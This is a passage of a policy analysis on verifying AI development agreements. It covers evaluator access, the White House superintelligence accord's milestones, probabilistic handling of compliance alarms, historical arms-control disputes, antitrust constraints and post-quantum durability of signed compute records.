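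It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI had broken Altman's pledge. Employees don't all have the same access, so a company can call almost any arrangement employee-like by comparing it with a junior employee's access. OpenAI also describes the four agreements as a first phase, which lets it say that fuller access is still to come. Anthropic's plan to match the access of its own risk assessment teams sets a more definite standard. An evaluator could list the records those teams can open and report any that it can't open itself.

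Releases are also so frequent that a company could easily replace a model before a four-month assessment of it ends. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, and by 3 December its newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Assessors would need to keep testing new versions, or at least state which versions their findings cover.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of its duties under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads or representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company should control and monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that the controls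 work, bring in an independent auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for overseeing all this.

None of the four layers, as described there, requires a company to serve the version that the auditor examined. The accord also leaves out some companies that sell access to other developers' models. Microsoft, for example, offers models from several developers, and its chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign.

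The accord has no legal force, and even if it did, its wording would make a breach hard to establish. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments points out that nobody can falsify this statement, since a company that adopts none of the layers may still believe that it should. The word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

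The White House made the promises more definite on 3 December, when officials met with the companies and announced dates. CNA reported four milestones:

| Milestone | Date | What an outsider could observe | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company names an auditor | What the auditor may see, and when it starts work |
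| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Whether an announcement appears | Which areas count as "critical", and when the controls must work |
| Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | Only what the company publishes | What the minimum is |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Whether the company reports a meeting | Whether a missed meeting is a breach, since companies only "aim" to hold it |

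On 1 January 2027, outsiders will be able to check for six announcements about internal controls, and a missing one would be good evidence of a missed deadline. It will be harder to check whether each company has hired an auditor, because the White House did not say that companies must name theirs. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, keep it confidential and still comply fully. It could also hire a firm to review its paperwork without letting the firm test a model, since hiring someone "to monitor model safety" could mean either.

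Wording the promises more precisely would close some of these gaps and take little effort. Each company could promise to publish, by a stated date, its auditor's name, the length of the contract and the identifier of every model version the auditor has tested. It could also promise to announce any unlisted version within a week of starting to serve it. Outsiders could see at once if the list was late. But until something like FlashProve works with ordinary floating-point services, they would have to compare replies or rely on evaluators inside the company to check whether the list was accurate.

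## From an anomaly to a finding of breach

Suppose inspectors re-run part of the suspected developer's declared work and the result doesn't match the record. The probability that the developer cheated depends partly on how common cheating is, which inspectors can't learn from the test.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose ten of 1,000 sites are cheating, and a test raises an alarm at 95% of cheating sites and 2% of honest ones. On average, it flags 9.5 of the ten cheating sites and about 20 of the 990 honest ones. Only 9.5 of roughly 29 alarms are real, so a flagged site has about a 32% chance of being in breach.

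The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before the test, the odds of cheating at a given site are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, because it is that many times more common at a cheating site than at an honest one:

1/99 × 47.5 ≈ 0.48, which is a probability of 32%

Two parties can agree on the likelihood ratio of 47.5 and still disagree about whether a breach occurred. A rival who believes that one site in ten cheats will put the chance of breach at 84%, while someone who thinks only one in a thousand cheats will put it below 5%. A technical body should therefore report the strength of the evidence and leave the starting odds to whoever has to rule. It also needs a basis for the detection and false-alarm rates. Trials at cooperative sites can measure the false-alarm rate, but the 95% detection rate has to come from tests in which people are paid to cheat, and a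 real cheat may be better at avoiding detection.

### A second alarm

If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag 9 of the 9.5 cheats and 0.4 of the 20 honest sites. A site that both tests flag therefore has about a 96% chance of being in breach. If the second test doesn't flag the site, the chance drops to about 2%.

Most of this gain can disappear if the tests share a cause of error. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms come from unlogged software updates that also set off the second test. About ten honest sites then fail both tests, along with nine cheating ones, so two alarms mean only a 47% chance of breach. Sharing even a tenth of the false alarms lowers the chance to 80%. If both tests rely on the same faulty power meter, the second adds no information and the chance stays at 32%.

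Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could answer all four questions about declared and undeclared work without relying on the other layers. The last column of the table gives examples of errors that two layers might still share.

| Layer | Evidence | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips' own logs of their work | A badly described workload could also fail the tap and sensor checks |
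| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The same bad description |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, compared with the declared work | The same bad description |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team would also stay silent in interviews |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | The same loyal team |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | The informant may be the same person who called the whistleblower line |

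A power reading and an employee's account are therefore stronger evidence together than two checks of the same log. Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. They think a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them.

The parties also need a rule for combining alarms from different layers. Suppose each of the six layers detects half of all breaches and raises a false alarm at 2% of honest sites, independently of the others. If the verifier investigates after one alarm, it catches 98% of breaches but also investigates 11% of honest sites. If it waits for two alarms, it catches 89% of breaches and investigates only 0.6% of honest sites. A sensible agreement might let the verifier ask questions after one alarm but require two before it sends inspectors.

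### A fault, a mistake or cheating

A failed check can have an innocent cause, such as a chip fault, a wrongly logged setting or a bug in the checking program. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these causes from cheating the "attribution problem" and warns that it can ruin an agreement in two ways. The threat of detection deters much less if a cheat can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but a verifier that treats every bug as a deliberate violation will soon destroy the agreement with false accusations.

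Inspectors can easily test some excuses. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors, which found rates of up to about one and up to about 30 per billion device-hours. In the earlier example, inspectors re-ran 30 segments of training that had taken about 500,000 chip-hours. Counting both the original work and the re-run, and treating each chip as one device, the higher rate gives a 3% chance of even one such error. If a developer blames cosmic rays for two failed segments, the chance of two such errors is about one in 2,000. Defective chips cause errors more often, but a developer that blames a defective chip can hand it over to the inspectors.

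The pattern of errors also helps identify the cause. If a single bit flipped, inspectors can trace the difference to one operation. A wrong software version should cause small differences in every segment that used it, while a substituted model will usually cause large ones. But a careful cheat will choose a violation that looks like a common mistake, so Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before they rely on it and record what its typical false alarms look like.

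Motive matters less if the agreement penalizes bad records separately from forbidden work. A developer that loses a log has broken its duty to keep one, whatever the reason, and could face a modest penalty without proof that it lied.

### From explanation to ruling

Cankaya says the parties must agree in advance on a procedure that ends by deciding whether an anomaly came from error or malice. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, which the parties could arrange as four steps: explanation, wider sampling, inspection and a ruling.

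Suppose one of the 30 segments fails. The developer must immediately preserve every file from the run, and it gets ten days to explain. It tells the inspectors that its engineers updated a program that week and the log kept the old version number. The inspectors re-run the segment with the new version, and it matches. This gives the explanation some support, but the developer had ten days to find a story that fits one known segment. The inspectors therefore pick other segments at random. Those from before the update should match only with the old version, and later ones only with the new. If they do, the log is corrected and the matter ends.

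If the explanation fails, the inspectors sample more of the run. Checking another 100 segments would take 1.7 million chip-hours, a tenth of the original compute. If ten of the 1,000 segments were false, the larger sample would have a little over a 60% chance of finding another. Baker and colleagues point out that honest developers have a reason to keep good records because they bear part of the burden of such investigations.

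Next, inspectors can count chips, read meters and interview the staff who worked on the run. They may also need to look at material that was previously open only to automated tests. Baker and colleagues would start with the developer's own relevant employees, who may already have access, and let the verifier's staff read the code only as a late resort. Similarly, the IAEA responds to some ambiguous findings at nuclear plants by measuring the whole stock again, which is slow and expensive.

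A developer that is cheating can use the time these steps take. If they last 70 days, a cluster of 10,000 chips could complete 60% of a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Keeping 10,000 H100s idle for 30 days would waste about $14 million of computing, at the $2 per chip-hour they assume. The agreement could make the accuser pay for this if the suspicion was wrong.

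### How many faults to forgive

An honest developer will fail some checks, so the parties need to set the number of failures that triggers an investigation. Suppose 1% of honest records fail for innocent reasons. In 300 checks, an honest developer will have three failures on average and eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight is a reasonable trigger.

This tolerance lets the developer hide some cheating among honest faults. If 1% of the records are false, the 300 checks will probably include some of them, but these add only about three failures to the three from honest faults, and the total reaches eight only a quarter of the time. If 3% are false, it reaches eight about 90% of the time.

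Counting failures over a longer period better separates cheats from honest developers. Four quarterly tests with this trigger would catch the 1% cheat at least once a year 69% of the time, but would also flag about 5% of honest developers. If the parties instead counted failures over all 1,200 checks and investigated at 21, they would catch the cheat about 76% of the time and flag only about 1% of honest developers. However, the cheat may then have a year before anyone reacts. The parties could use both tests, or reduce innocent failures by making re-runs match exactly.

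Baker and colleagues suggest another defence against a party that commits many small, deniable violations. The other parties could impose part of the penalty for each violation, or the full penalty with some probability.

### A radar and missing weapons

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, to make it harder to build a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inside the Soviet Union and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

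Both sides knew where the radar was, so they argued about its purpose, much as a developer and an auditor might argue about whether a workload is research. They had a standing commission for such questions, but it could not rule against either of them. Soviet officials let American congressmen visit the site in 1987. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit until October 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and anyone who had accepted the original explanation would have missed a real breach.

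Iraq shows the opposite error. In 2002 inspectors could not account for chemical and biological weapons that Iraq had once possessed. American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq still had such weapons, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators then found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed the weapons in 1991, mostly without inspectors present, and could not document their destruction.

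Iraq had failed to account for its weapons, but that didn't mean it still had them. Similarly, in an AI case, missing logs for 20 million chip-hours would prove bad record-keeping but would not show what the chips had computed.

The Iraq assessment also had shared errors. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims reached analysts in almost 100 reports. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that he had made up his claims. It also found that an apparent increase in activity at suspected chemical sites may have been partly due to satellites photographing them more often. A verifier that doubles its checks at a suspected data centre should likewise expect to find more anomalies there, even if its operator is honest.

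### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions could not always be distinguished from earthquakes by instruments alone, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. War on the Rocks recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests.

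Suppose the Soviet Union had 100 ambiguous tremors a year and five were secret tests. Inspecting three tremors at random would give a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would give a 31% chance. Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would do better. Such calculations cannot show that 14% is too low or that 31% is enough. War on the Rocks argues that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

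The choice depends on which error the parties fear more. Let F be the harm from acting against an honest party, and M the harm from failing to act against a cheat. If acting correctly costs nothing, action is worthwhile when the chance of breach, p, satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

If a wrongful sanction does four times as much harm as a missed breach, the chance of breach should exceed 80% before anyone imposes a sanction. A request for an explanation does so little harm that a chance of a few per cent is enough. A single alarm that puts the chance of breach at 32% would justify questions and further sampling, and perhaps a short pause, but not a sanction. Even when governments agree on the chance of breach, they will disagree about how much harm wrongful sanctions and missed breaches do.

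### Standards of proof

Other fields have already chosen thresholds, though they apply them to different questions.

| Standard | Question | One alarm (32%) | Two independent alarms (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test with a 5% limit on false alarms | Would an honest site rarely produce this result? | Yes | Yes |
| Limited assurance | Did the auditor's limited checks turn up nothing to suggest that the report is materially wrong? | No, unless someone explains it | No |
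| Reasonable assurance | Does the auditor have enough evidence to state that the report is materially correct? | No, unless someone explains it | No |
| Civil standard in court | Is a breach more likely than not? | No | Yes |
| International Court of Justice, for exceptionally grave charges | Is the evidence fully conclusive? | No | Doubtful |

The first row is the easiest to misread. A result that only 2% of honest sites would produce is enough to trigger an alarm in the statistical test. After one such alarm the site is still probably honest, but the alarm is useful for deciding where to look next.

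Auditors ask whether there is enough evidence that a company's report is right, so an unexplained anomaly can prevent a clean audit report even though it wouldn't prove a breach in court. Limited assurance may be enough for routine compute reports, since it is cheaper and lets auditors cover more companies. Reasonable assurance requires much more testing but still doesn't amount to certainty.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can let a foreign investor buy an American company on agreed conditions. Before anyone signs, it considers whether those conditions are effective, verifiable and monitorable. Pachocki's perplexity limit would fail this test now because it has no number, so debating the standard of proof for a breach would be pointless.

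### Who could rule

Companies can name arbitrators in a contract or make their promises to a regulator. An auditor can establish the facts, but shouldn't decide whether they amount to a breach if the accused company pays the auditor's fees.

States have fewer options. A joint commission can clear up misunderstandings, but either side can block a finding, as with the radar. The IAEA's board can find a country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An article in War on the Rocks describes a possible jointly governed technical secretariat that would compare computing records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two don't match. The two governments would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. A panel with one member from each side and a neutral chair could then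 rule on the secretariat's findings. Neither government could be forced to accept the ruling, but ignoring it would be more awkward than rejecting a rival's accusation.

Competition law limits what companies can do on their own. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that American courts could treat a joint promise to slow AI development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. If a court decides that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, the agreement is automatically illegal, and even a compelling safety reason is unlikely to change that. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court weighs its benefits against the harm to competition. A law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. European law also prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", though it allows exemptions.

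A company accused of exceeding a joint limit could argue that the agreement was illegal under antitrust law and that no court should enforce it. Rivals that jointly refused to do business with a company that broke the limit could face a boycott claim. Sharing the evidence is also a problem, because training schedules and chip use are the kind of information that competitors shouldn't exchange.

An independent body could receive the records and tell the other companies only whether each had complied. That would reduce the problem of competitors sharing information but wouldn't make the limit itself legal. Holland & Knight notes that each company can accept embedded evaluators separately, without coordinating with competitors. A shared limit would be much safer for the companies if the government imposed it or Congress passed an exemption.

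### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

A War on the Rocks article argues that verification measures can undermine one another, because better access also reveals more secrets. Even reports that give only totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. A verifier can combine these clues with satellite images and hiring records, or store them until it has better AI to analyse them. The article therefore calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected party can confirm that inspectors collected and kept only what they needed to judge compliance.

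The argument is strongest for the later steps of an investigation. A verifier that wants to learn the other party's secrets has a reason to treat accidental faults as suspicious, because each unresolved alarm gives its inspectors more access. The parties could discourage this by using neutral inspectors and allowing each side only a few intrusive inspections a year. That limit would bring back the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

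The argument is weaker for automatic checks that return only pass or fail. Three hundred such results carry at most 300 bits, about as much as 38 characters of plain text. Greater accuracy can also mean less intrusion. If exact re-runs cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%, one alarm would mean an 83% chance of breach, and inspectors in the example would have to investigate two honest sites instead of 20. According to War on the Rocks, whether filtering can work against a hostile state is conjecture.

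### Evidence that has to last

The dispute over the radar took six years, so computing records must remain convincing for at least that long. Many records carry a digital signature, which the signer makes with a secret key and anyone can check with a matching public key. Somebody who works out the secret key in 2032 could sign a false log and date it 2027. A developer could also disown a genuine log by claiming it was forged.

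On 2 December 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA separately called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two descriptions are compatible if the agencies expect the danger to grow. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

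The NSA also told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several older methods, including some that companies use to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA didn't say anyone had broken these methods. They add that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to research Anthropic had just published on newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

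One of those newer methods, ML-DSA, produces signatures. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said its theoretical quantum attack beat earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The company still considered ML-DSA among the strongest methods available, but had less long-term confidence in the mathematics behind it.

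Hash commitments don't depend on a secret key, and the known quantum attack on common older signatures doesn't work on them. A quantum computer could speed up a search for a second file with the same hash, but for a 256-bit hash it would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, far too many to be practical. Since the agencies named no algorithm, we can't confirm from their statement that hashes are unaffected. A cautious developer could commit to each file with two unrelated hash functions, so a forger would have to break both.

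A hash alone doesn't show who supplied it or when. Both parties should therefore store every hash when it arrives and give a copy to a neutral third party. They can also re-sign old records with a newer method while the old signatures are still trustworthy. Evidence from monitors built into chips is likely to be the most vulnerable, because the monitors' signing keys may be part of the hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that such components may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

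A rival can copy encrypted evidence now and read it later if the encryption fails. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Cankaya's design avoids this risk because only hashes leave the data centre.
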